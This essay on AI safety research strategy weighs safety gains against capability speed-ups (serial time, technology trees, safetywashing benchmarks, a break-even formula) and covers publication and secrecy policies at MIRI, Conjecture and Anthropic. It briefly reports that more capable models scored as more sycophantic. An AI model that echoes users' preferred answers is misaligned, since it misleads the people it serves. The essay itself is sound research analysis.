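One critic of the ratio argues that only counterfactual effects should count, because most capability advances would have happened anyway, while much safety research would not. The critic also fears that people who insist on a good ratio will choose harmless but useless projects, because a serious solution to alignment probably requires thinking about more powerful designs.

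The ratio of safety benefit to capability speed-up is also unreliable when both are small, because a slight error in either estimate can change it greatly. This is the case for IDA, which probably sped up capabilities only slightly compared with what would have happened without it, even counting Deep Cogito, and has had little safety benefit so far.

One participant in a discussion of *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* called its model's assumption that everything depends on which research total is reached first "controversial, and hopefully false". If people have years to work on AGI while it develops, the model isn't very useful. Another participant pointed out that the model ignores research that has to happen in sequence, where each extra researcher in a given year adds less than the one before.

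### Time that extra people can't replace

Nate Soares bases his argument against ratios on this last point. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, he says he occasionally hears people defend their research by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such research does more harm than good.

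In his example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of those person-years in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. These four pieces can run side by side, so the earliest finish is 25 years from now. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer is therefore fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

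Soares calls the scarce resource serial time, meaning the calendar time research takes because its steps must happen in order. He thinks theoretical work needs the most. Einstein needed years to develop general relativity, and a field sometimes builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation finds better ones. Observing how current models behave takes much less serial time, because many people can do it at once. He also thinks alignment researchers don't "stack". Talented newcomers usually start their own research directions, so four times as many people don't finish in a quarter of the time.

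The example is stark because AGI arrives just after the research would finish. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the research would already be too late. Nobody knows the date, so suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance that it arrives after year 25 is 62.5%, and moving every date forward by two years lowers this to 57.5%. The project therefore reduces the chance that the research finishes in time by five percentage points, which is a lot, but some projects might be worth it.

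Extra resources may also replace some of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, includes a scenario in which safety research has k times its usual share of computing power. People then learn about safety this many times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5√k

With 20 times the share, they learn only 2.74 times as fast. By this formula, researchers who lose half their time need nine times the computing power to learn as much. The formula is an assumption, but a plausible middle position between a ratio that treats all research as interchangeable and a model in which research that takes 25 years can never be done in 24.

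A reader of Soares's post asked whether building AGI also needs serial time. If it does, and dual-use projects only help with the parallel part, those projects may hardly bring AGI closer. The reader guessed that Soares would disagree because he thinks AGI needs few further serial steps.

### Research that has to wait for capable systems

Some alignment work can't begin until suitable models exist. A commenter on Soares's post gave an example from interpretability. The parts of a network that detect visual patterns mostly make sense to people in a large network trained on photographs, but make no sense in a small one trained on handwritten digits. Christiano had the same problem with debate, which needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

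Some safety research can't start until a certain kind of model exists, so a project's effect on safety depends partly on whether it brings forward that model, AGI, or both. Suppose the research takes ten years, the model arrives in year 15, and AGI arrives in year 26. The research finishes in year 25, one year before AGI. If a project brings both the model and AGI forward by two years, the research still finishes one year before AGI. If it brings only AGI forward by two years, the research finishes a year too late, whereas if it brings only the model forward, the research finishes three years before AGI.

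A second commenter cared about a similar gap, between when people understand roughly what AGI will look like and when it becomes strongly superhuman, and thought that building systems near the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen it. Another asked why such work wouldn't bring the end of the gap forward just as much as the beginning. For RLHF, Christiano's answer is that useful products spread investment over more years and make a late rush less likely, but that is a guess about how investors behave.

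Soares expects only a few years between the first primitive AGI and disaster. Many more researchers would work on alignment then, but they couldn't do 25 years of sequential work in five. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that faster development leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each one, so they will have made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

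In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can leave building capable systems to the many people already working on capabilities, and study those systems afterwards. Meanwhile, they can work on the many neglected safety problems that don't require such systems. This is a good reason not to build a stronger model just to study it. The argument is weaker for RLHF, because researchers needed a particular method that few others were developing.

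Other readers doubted that alignment needs a deep theory. One suggested that a practical "craft" of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help people improve the craft in time for the generation after. OpenAI's plan for automated research relies on something like this. Another reader pointed out that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. The reply was that engineers can only divide up the work once somebody knows what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage.

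Anthropic's agents found fixes for ten alignment failures in runs of up to 48 hours each, which is evidence that practical alignment work can advance quickly. But if agents make it this easy to do work in parallel, time for work that must be done in sequence becomes scarcer by comparison, and research that gives up some of that time for more parallel work becomes less worthwhile.

Some of the disagreement comes from different reasons for wanting slower development. *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes between wanting protective technology to come first, wanting AI to advance gradually, and wanting more years before it arrives. The ratio view is about order, the commenter who wanted a longer gap cared about gradualness, and Soares wants more years. Extra years also help with things other than technology, such as laws and social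 norms, which are left out when safety research is compared only with capability research.

### What a result unlocks

Charlie Steiner says that a ratio of safety value to capability gain can summarise a decision but doesn't help him make one. He prefers to think of research as a strategy game with a technology tree, in which each discovery makes some later discoveries easier. The final discoveries are designs for superintelligent AI, only some of which people can align. As soon as anyone discovers a design of either kind, the hastiest researchers start building it. Only some of the players care which kind comes first. Others want profit, knowledge for its own sake, or superintelligence of any sort.

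A powerful player should head for a safe design by the shortest path that doesn't pass too close to a dangerous one. A weak player can't choose the field's direction, so Steiner advises predicting where most researchers will end up and preparing whatever would help safe designs there. Christiano's early work on RLHF fits this advice well. He expected deep learning to dominate and wanted a way to put complicated human preferences into deep learning systems before companies needed one.

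Steiner suggests imagining who else would want a result and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. Plenty of people wanted IDA's training loop, but they already had it from expert iteration. Debate looks better on this test, because a company has little use for a debate between two models unless it needs to supervise them.

The value of a result can also change quickly. In 2023, process supervision looked like a step towards strong reasoning that people had approved line by line. After DeepSeek trained a model to reason well using automatic checks on final answers, improving process supervision in maths became less likely to speed up capabilities, but also less likely to influence how companies train their models.

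The main difficulty is that nobody knows what the tree looks like. One commenter argued that on weak enough computers even a brilliant algorithm couldn't take over the world, so a discovery may be harmless today and dangerous once better chips exist. Another replied that the computers of 2023 were already powerful enough. The two would therefore judge the same discovery differently, and Steiner had no general way to settle such disputes. He advised people to take disagreement seriously but sometimes go ahead anyway.

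### A checklist for single projects

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted something that researchers could apply to one paper at a time. On the questionnaire described earlier, researchers name one way the work could hasten capabilities or danger, and tick a box for each of these that applies:

1. The work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study.
2. It helps with general goals, such as reasoning or following clear instructions.
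3. It improves an ability that is known to go with general intelligence or education in people.
4. It improves safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

They filled it in for Jiminy Cricket, their own 2021 project in which AI agents play 25 text adventure games. They had labelled actions in the games as morally good or bad, so they could measure how well an agent behaved separately from how well it played. Most of the games were already in an existing collection, so the project added little new material for training better players. But to finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they had made a widely used software library generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, which they reported as a contribution to capabilities. They left the second box blank because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

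That was probably the right decision, but the researchers made it about their own project. The questionnaire requires people to look for side effects and write them down, but they decide for themselves which are small enough to ignore.

Some side effects are also hard to measure. Researchers who developed a method for reading and adjusting how a language model represents ideas such as honesty later completed the questionnaire for their own work. They thought the method did little for capabilities because it only makes small adjustments to a trained model. They worried most that people might become less afraid of AI deception and race harder to build AI.

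RLHF and process supervision in maths would each tick at least the first two boxes. The questionnaire also has a box for methods that strongly reduce capabilities, since competition discourages companies from using them. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick it for adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Ideally, they want research to leave capabilities roughly unchanged, while supporters of a negative alignment tax would rather see them rise.

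### Correlating safety scores with capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise researchers to measure each method's effect on both safety and general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined safety tests more broadly in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. This is easy to do if more capable models automatically score higher on a safety test.

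They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum is the model's capability score, and it accounted for 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

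ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth in safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models scored better on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
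|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful help | −31.4% |
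| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so several of these safety tests look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are open to safetywashing. They especially criticise oversight research, complaining that "oversight" now often refers to step-by-step feedback and better maths scores.

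Some researchers want safety work to focus on problems that won't go away as models grow. Sycophancy is a good candidate, since the more capable models were more sycophantic. It was also the failure that Anthropic's agents did least to fix.

Sometimes the problem is how researchers calculate a score. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, correlated at 95.5% with accuracy on one large test. It adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one model assigns 60% probability to each of its answers and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model assigns 99% and is right 90% of the time. Its penalties are 0.008 for overconfidence and 0.09 for uncertainty, a total of 0.098. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is right more often. When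 Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models doesn't show what causes it. Greater capability may make models more pleasing to people, or companies that can afford large models may also spend more on training them to please people. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 64.2% for MT-Bench even among models without chat training, which suggests that capability explains much of the correlation, but their figures can't fully separate the two explanations.

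The correlation also doesn't measure the effect of a particular method. Across many models, those with greater abilities tend to give answers people like more, but RLHF made people like InstructGPT's answers much more with little change in its abilities.

Debate is an even clearer case. Khan and colleagues took their stories from QuALITY, the benchmark with the highest correlation in the table. More capable models answer its questions better when they can read the story. But the debate judges couldn't read it, and the correlation doesn't measure how much debate helped them.

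Ren and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They accept that the Brier score can fairly compare two methods on the same model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

Some of the figures are also imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 62% would be consistent with a true value from about 30% to 80%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models come from the same families.

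Later work has mostly looked at agents, and its results are more mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that safety and capability seem only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that *Safetywashing* measured the broad influence of capability without running matched comparisons of the same agent. It also cites a check where four agent-safety benchmarks gave largely different rankings of 12 models. If safety tests rank the same models differently, their correlations with capability are hard to interpret.

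It is also hard to decide what a safety score should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is too weak to help anyone design a weapon. By that standard, almost any capability gain is a loss for safety, which explains WMDP's strongly negative figure. Even a careful score may not change anyone's behaviour. The benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often didn't know whether anyone was using their safety tests.

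### A break-even calculation

None of these methods gives a price for lost time. A simple rule is that research is worth doing if

gain in the chance of success > months lost × value of a month

where the value of a month is how much one extra month would raise the chance that powerful AI goes well. Both the gain and the months lost should be counterfactual.

Suppose a project raises the chance of success by half a percentage point and brings powerful AI one month closer. A month is roughly the top of Christiano's one-to-four-week estimate for ChatGPT. The project breaks even if an extra month would also have raised the chance of success by half a point.

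The commenter who cared about the gap between understanding AGI and superintelligence guessed that doubling that gap would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. If the gap is five years, losing one month reduces that value by only about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. In the version of Soares's example with an uncertain arrival date, two years are worth five points, or about 0.2 points a month.

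A much higher figure comes from the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which uses an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the last stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A system of outside safety assessments and limits on risk lowers this to about 40%, and there is time for about a year of delay. Dividing the 35-point reduction by 12 months gives 2.9 percentage points a month. This overstates the benefit of delay, because the assessments and limits would presumably reduce the risk too.

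| Basis for the value of a month | Value of a month | Net effect of the project |
|---|---|---|
| The commenter's guess, with a five-year gap | 0.02 points | +0.48 points |
| Soares's example with an uncertain date | 0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| The AI Futures example | 2.9 points | −2.4 points |

The same project is clearly good in the first row and very bad in the last. The highest value is well over 100 times the lowest, so whether the project gains 0.4 or 0.6 points hardly matters by comparison.

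One reason for the difference is that the months come at different times. In the AI Futures example, companies make the second half of their progress in the final three months, so a month of delay then is very valuable. A project that brings every stage forward equally, as RLHF may have done, leaves the length of that final period unchanged and only takes away a less valuable month before it. A project that makes AI better at AI research could shorten the final period itself, so each month lost should count at the higher value.

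Some people would even give certain months a negative value. Critch, for example, thinks powerful AI could also come too late.

### Where the methods disagree

The verdicts below are rough, and someone with different estimates could reasonably change several of them.

| Research | Ratio | Serial time | Technology tree | Tests and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Unclear, because both effects look small | Good for theory about keeping models aligned, poor for the training loop | Unlocked little, since the loop already existed | No test of its main safety claim |
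| RLHF | Fair on Christiano's estimates, poor on Habryka's | Poor, unless later alignment work had to wait for it | Mixed, since it helped both chatbots and later oversight research | Looks like capability research |
| Process supervision | Good in 2023, weaker since | Poor | Lost influence when automatic checks worked better | Looks like capability research in maths |
| Debate | Good | Fair, since it adds little speed | Good, because few others need it | Correlated dataset, but a distinct measure of oversight |
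| Weak-to-strong training | Uncertain | Fair if it needs today's strong models | Risky, because it could improve work that no one can check | The best results were on ordinary tasks |
| Automated alignment research | Depends on who gets the agents | Poor, because it mostly adds parallel work | Could unlock both safe and dangerous systems | Individual fixes look good, but the tests don't cover the system that finds them |

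The methods give the most similar results for debate, which seems to help oversight without doing much for capabilities. Their results differ most for RLHF. Whether it was a good idea depends heavily on how much later alignment research needed it and how soon companies would have developed it themselves.

This weighing matters most for automated research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because it is harder to measure, and that people and institutions may not speed up at all. If so, even a company that divides its agents equally between safety and capabilities could make it more likely that new capabilities arrive before the safety work they require.

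### Motivated reasoning

A commenter on Soares's post noted that most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach almost any conclusion about its value, and they will naturally want to think their own work is good. The person who proposed the dual-useness ratio expects this bias to affect many people who join a company such as OpenAI to work on alignment. They look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to describe favourably to their friends. People who have many ideas and give them up easily should do better than people attached to one big idea.

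Money and reputation add to the problem. Ren and colleagues say that people often accept work as safety research because a well-known safety team produced it, that companies want to look responsible, and that researchers describe their projects in ways that appeal to funders. Once people earn a living from a line of research, it can be very hard to stop, especially if only they know enough to evaluate it.

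The bias can also run the other way. Someone who already dislikes an AI company can make any of its research look harmful by assigning a high enough value to a month. It would help if people wrote down that value before looking at a project, and then used it for every project of the same kind. A researcher who values a month at 2 points when judging a rival's work and at 0.02 when judging their own has probably chosen the numbers to fit a conclusion they already held.

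## Publishing, withholding and selective sharing

Researchers who decide that a project is worth doing must also decide who should see the results. In *Information hazards*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He notes that most people presume spreading knowledge is good, and that hardly anyone openly defends keeping others ignorant. Some alignment researchers have come close to defending it, and in 2018 one alignment organisation stopped publishing most of its work.

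### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a new line of research in 2017 to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that people could understand and aim from the start. In the *2018 update*, MIRI's Nate Soares explains that most results would now stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. He doesn't say who would make that decision.

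He was worried partly because nobody could tell where MIRI's ideas would lead. They might turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If the sides of a square room are between 3.9 and 4.1 metres long, its area is between 15.21 and 16.81 square metres. This method keeps track of errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so if MIRI's theory was similar, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. But the theory might resemble probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a cat in a picture but was central to the invention of machine learning. In that case, publishing could help people build dangerous AI five or ten years later.

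Soares accepts that this danger is smaller if deep learning is already close to producing AGI, because a new theory wouldn't have time to influence capabilities. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Soares also expected secrecy to make research faster. Researchers who worried that their ideas might help capabilities tended to avoid having those ideas. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which ran to hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in a few equations.

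MIRI expected withholding research to have drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing people, outside scientists couldn't point out its mistakes, and donors would have less information for judging its work. If it released a result late, other people would have less time to build on it and might already have wasted effort finding it themselves. Soares still predicted a significant net gain in research speed.

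Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. He didn't know whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. Some staff left. MIRI kept most of its other research private by default too, though it published some theory, including a framework for reasoning when all of your hypotheses may be false. Donors gave about $6.4 million in 2020, so money was less of a problem than MIRI had feared.

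Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because ambitious theories often fail when the research is published too. But the failure is some evidence against Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up the work. Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to judge which of his three explanations is right, so another group could spend years on the same failed approach. By 2024, MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader of MIRI's strategy update that year welcomed the change and argued that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down capabilities.

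### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an alignment start-up, wrote much more detailed rules in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI, not facts that are merely embarrassing. The obvious examples are code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The policy also covers the fact that Conjecture uses a published technique for faster training, or is even interested in one, because revealing this draws attention to the technique.

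| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move one level towards openness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator must agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and the company assumes it can never take the information back |

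Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator and knew every secret. He and the project's leader chose a secrecy level when each project began. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could justify refusing. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret. People who leaked on purpose would lose their jobs. Conjecture told its staff to share secrets aloud instead of in writing where possible, and not to brag about them, "especially to romantic interests".

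Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which reprints the rules with a commentary, explains why the company didn't simply trust everyone. If each person has a probability p of keeping all the secrets, the chance that n people all do so is

pⁿ

If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. These figures assume that people leak independently, which isn't quite true of colleagues who talk to one another.

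A reader noticed that as more people learn a secret, it becomes not only more likely to leak but also harder to release deliberately, since everyone on the project has to agree. By the same formula, if each member is 95% likely to agree to a release, a team of five will agree 77% of the time and a team of 20 only 36% of the time.

Other readers worried that the process would be slow. One wanted a single person to make each decision, with deadlines such as a month for outside advisers and the same day for simple questions about whom a researcher could talk to. This reader also thought Leahy would struggle to plan if nobody else knew everything he knew. Another complained that the document describes a procedure but doesn't explain how to recognise a dangerous idea, apart from giving a few examples. The criticism is fair, but MIRI's experience suggests that nobody could have written a reliable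 test.

Conjecture admits that secrecy has drawbacks. It says that 99% of ideas are "brain food", which is valuable only because people share it. It also expected keeping secrets to be emotionally hard, and stressed or lonely people are more likely to leak. One reader asked for a progress report after six months and remarked that the policy itself might prevent one. Nobody can measure the policy's main benefit, because it would consist of leaks that never happened.

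### What Anthropic holds back

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic sorts its research by purpose. It says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, such as more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It puts RLHF in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", along with debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Its last category, "alignment science", covers research on how well such methods work and whether models are really aligned.

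Anthropic says that RLHF was safety research because its later work on oversight depended on it. But the disputed work is often both safety and capabilities research. A better reinforcement learning algorithm counts as capabilities research, while a better way to apply reinforcement learning to human preferences could count as alignment research, even if both improve the same chatbot by the same amount. Anthropic also says it considers no research area automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, with a formal review for difficult cases, but it seems to have explained that review in much less detail than Conjecture explained its own.

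Anthropic also tried to be careful about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Holding Claude back probably delayed the public display of such capabilities only briefly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

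Anthropic later became much more willing to release models. One critic says its leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier of capabilities. According to the critic, it later released models such as Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change. In 2026, Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5 as "a step change improvement" on its earlier Opus models. A company can sell a model without publishing how it works, so these releases don't contradict Anthropic's statements about publishing research. But if Habryka is right about ChatGPT, a successful product can speed up AI development by attracting investment, even when the methods stay secret.

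Anthropic still publishes a good deal of dual-use alignment work, including the code for its automated researchers.

### Interpretability and induction heads

Good enough interpretability research might let people tell when a model is lying, but it might also let them find out why a model is bad at arithmetic and build a better one. In 2023, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* asked whether such findings could advance capabilities faster than alignment. It concludes that the answer depends on how much a particular result helps each.

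People on the worried side often mention induction heads, circuits in a language model that copy earlier patterns. If a story introduces a Dr Okonkwo and "Dr" later appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Dr" and makes the word that followed it, "Okonkwo", a more likely continuation. Anthropic says its researchers discovered a mechanism that seems to account for a significant part of "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it.

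H3, a 2022 architecture, drew on this work. It was meant to handle long texts with less computation than the transformer, the standard design for language models. Its designers tested earlier alternatives to the transformer on two small puzzles and found that these models were bad at recalling and comparing earlier words. They then designed H3 to solve both puzzles. One puzzle is named after induction heads, and the designers cite Anthropic's research on them. The other is associative recall, which researchers had used to test neural networks since at least 2014. Interpretability therefore informed the design, mainly by suggesting what to test, but the designers could perhaps have found the same weakness with associative recall alone.

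*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims that studying attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words, has led to many fundamental improvements. The essay counts informal analysis as interpretability, so much of this work may have had little to do with safety. It also encourages researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models, which would make capability gains the aim of their work rather than a side effect.

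In the 2023 discussion, one participant said that anyone trying to build AGI as fast as possible should do a good amount of interpretability research and try to hire Chris Olah, one of the field's leading researchers. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* disagreed and saw no reason for general caution about the field. They would withhold a result only if they had a specific suspicion about it, as physicists once withheld research on graphite that could help people build nuclear reactors and bombs.

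MIRI's default was nearly the opposite, since it treated ideas close to alignment as potentially relevant to capabilities until somebody showed they were harmless. The commenter's rule works well if researchers can recognise a dangerous result when they find it. The physicists could because they already had a bomb in mind, but somebody who finds a copying circuit in a small language model has much less basis for judging whether the result is dangerous.

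Another participant thought interpretability was good overall because it would steer companies towards models that people can understand. Someone replied that you can understand every component and still not understand the AGI built from them.

One participant guessed that publication norms like these could change the speed of capability progress by around 10%, which might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. If powerful AI is ten years away, a 10% change is about a year, so each month would change that chance by roughly 0.01 to 0.08 points. That is near the low end of the monthly estimates people have suggested. The participant also thought it reasonable to believe that publication norms hardly matter.

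### The case for openness

Interpretability also shows why researchers need to see one another's work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them directly because their methods were inconsistent. If either group had kept its paper private, the other might have gone on believing an incomplete explanation and built a safety test on it.

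A lack of outside criticism is a serious problem for alignment because researchers can't always wait for a failure to expose their mistakes. A group that keeps its research secret can bring in its own critics, but they are likely to share many of its assumptions.

Publishing also attracts new researchers. Students learn about interpretability from published papers, and people with unusual ideas can join in without knowing anyone at the right organisation. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* thought organisers could recruit more safely by holding workshops and choosing whom to invite. That would probably work for people the organisers already know of, but would miss many others.

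Developers also can't adopt a safer method if they don't know about it. Suppose a small group finds a reliable way to detect deception but never trains a large model itself. The finding won't help until it reaches the companies that train large models, including the careless ones, which may need it most. Soares acknowledges that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI. Secrecy therefore only makes sense as a delay, unless the group keeping the secret expects to build the AI itself or the finding is too dangerous for anyone to use.

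### Why results are hard to contain

The strongest reason for delay is that a group can always publish a result later but can't make it secret again once it has. Conjecture warns that trying to hide something after publication may only draw attention to it. People who read a proposal for its safety value also can't control what other readers do with it. Deep Cogito, for example, took the name and general plan of IDA from public writing and applied the plan to training commercial models.

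Even a vague description of a method can help competitors. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, but it kept most of the details private. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. DeepSeek had probably started before the announcement, so it may not have needed the hint. But anyone choosing between several approaches learned from the announcement that one of them worked, which can save a lot of money on failed experiments. This makes Conjecture's rule against revealing even an interest in a technique easier to understand.

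How long a result stays secret depends on how soon someone else finds it. If other researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each month, it stays secret for 20 months on average, provided it doesn't leak. If they have a 50% chance, it stays secret for two. Popular subjects such as reinforcement learning for language models are probably closer to the second case, where researchers who keep a result secret gain only a few weeks and miss a lot of useful criticism. Strange theoretical work like MIRI's is closer to the first, but its consequences are the hardest to predict and its authors most need outside criticism.

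### Options in between

Researchers have options between total secrecy and wide publicity. One adviser thought that making RLHF need fewer human judgements would probably help alignment, but might also help capabilities. The adviser didn't normally recommend such research, and suggested that anyone doing it work privately, or at least not promote the results to raise money. A critic replied that needing fewer judgements could be very valuable for safety. If a company has 50,000 minutes of human attention and training requires 50,000 comparisons, each one gets a minute. If training requires only 1,000, an expert can spend 50 minutes on each and catch mistakes that a hurried contractor would miss.

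The same critic pointed out that the adviser was willing to recommend research that uses RLHF as a building block, such as training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Such training could also make a chatbot more attractive to companies by making it less likely to say something offensive. This is a good objection to treating RLHF improvements as a special case, though it could be a reason to keep both kinds of research private.

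Some participants in the interpretability debate distinguished between putting a paper on the internet and advertising it through a company's social media account. Specialists can still check a paper that gets no publicity, but fewer people who want to build a product will come across it. Withholding publicity probably protects less in 2026 than it did in 2023, because AI agents can search through many more obscure papers than a person has time to read.

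Researchers can also share results only with selected groups. Guest and colleagues suggest giving some dual-use findings only to people who work on reducing AI risks, with national AI safety institutes helping to pass them on. An institute could choose recipients more consistently than a researcher who sends the paper to friends. But it would answer to a government, which might itself be untrustworthy. Another proposal is for members of a network across organisations to share results freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance the frontier.

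Conjecture's formula shows how hard it is to keep a finding secret among many people. If five organisations each tell 20 people, and each person is 99% likely to keep the secret, the chance that all 100 do is 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, each person would have to be 99.9% reliable. Companies that build frontier models must be in the network if they are to adopt its safety methods. If they are included, some members will have strong reasons to use the same findings to make AI more capable.

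Members would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Under one proposed rule, people would keep quiet about anything another person considered too dangerous to spread, even if they themselves disagreed, unless they had also learned it from somewhere other than alignment researchers. A reader objected that if a researcher describes her own work to a friend, a worried stranger shouldn't be able to stop the friend from repeating it. Some people think almost everything is dangerous, so the rule could let the most anxious person decide what everyone else can share.

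Researchers can also choose a rule before the work begins, as Conjecture did. Someone with an impressive result has a career incentive to decide that it is safe to publish, so it helps to decide beforehand what would make a result unsafe. If a public project unexpectedly runs into a possible capability gain, Conjecture advises starting a separate secret project to find out how dangerous it is. The original project can stay public if the findings are reassuring.

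Under one proposal, outsiders could supervise secret research without reading it. Interviewers would speak confidentially with members of alignment projects and publish only the answers to five questions. These are whether the organisation has a process for managing accidental harm, whether anyone independent has checked that process, whether it has ever led the organisation to cut back a project, whether dangerous capabilities were the reason, and whether the interviewers think the project does more good than harm. The proposer admits that employees may be too positive and that the proposal depends on people trusting the interviewers. Even so, honest answers would have given donors to MIRI or Conjecture useful information.

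### Who gets left out

In 2023, a reader of Charlie Steiner's technology-tree essay worried that safety researchers were hiding insights from one another while capability researchers talked openly. Some people interested in alignment had expected programs like AgentGPT, which set a language model to work through a series of tasks on its own, but others were surprised and might have prepared if somebody had told them. The reader still thought that, on balance, the existing policies should stay for now.

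Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 had a similar drawback. If some safety problems appear only in large models, as the company argues, most outside researchers could not start on them until months after Anthropic's own staff. Giving a few outside safety researchers access would have reduced this drawback and drawn much less publicity than a public release.
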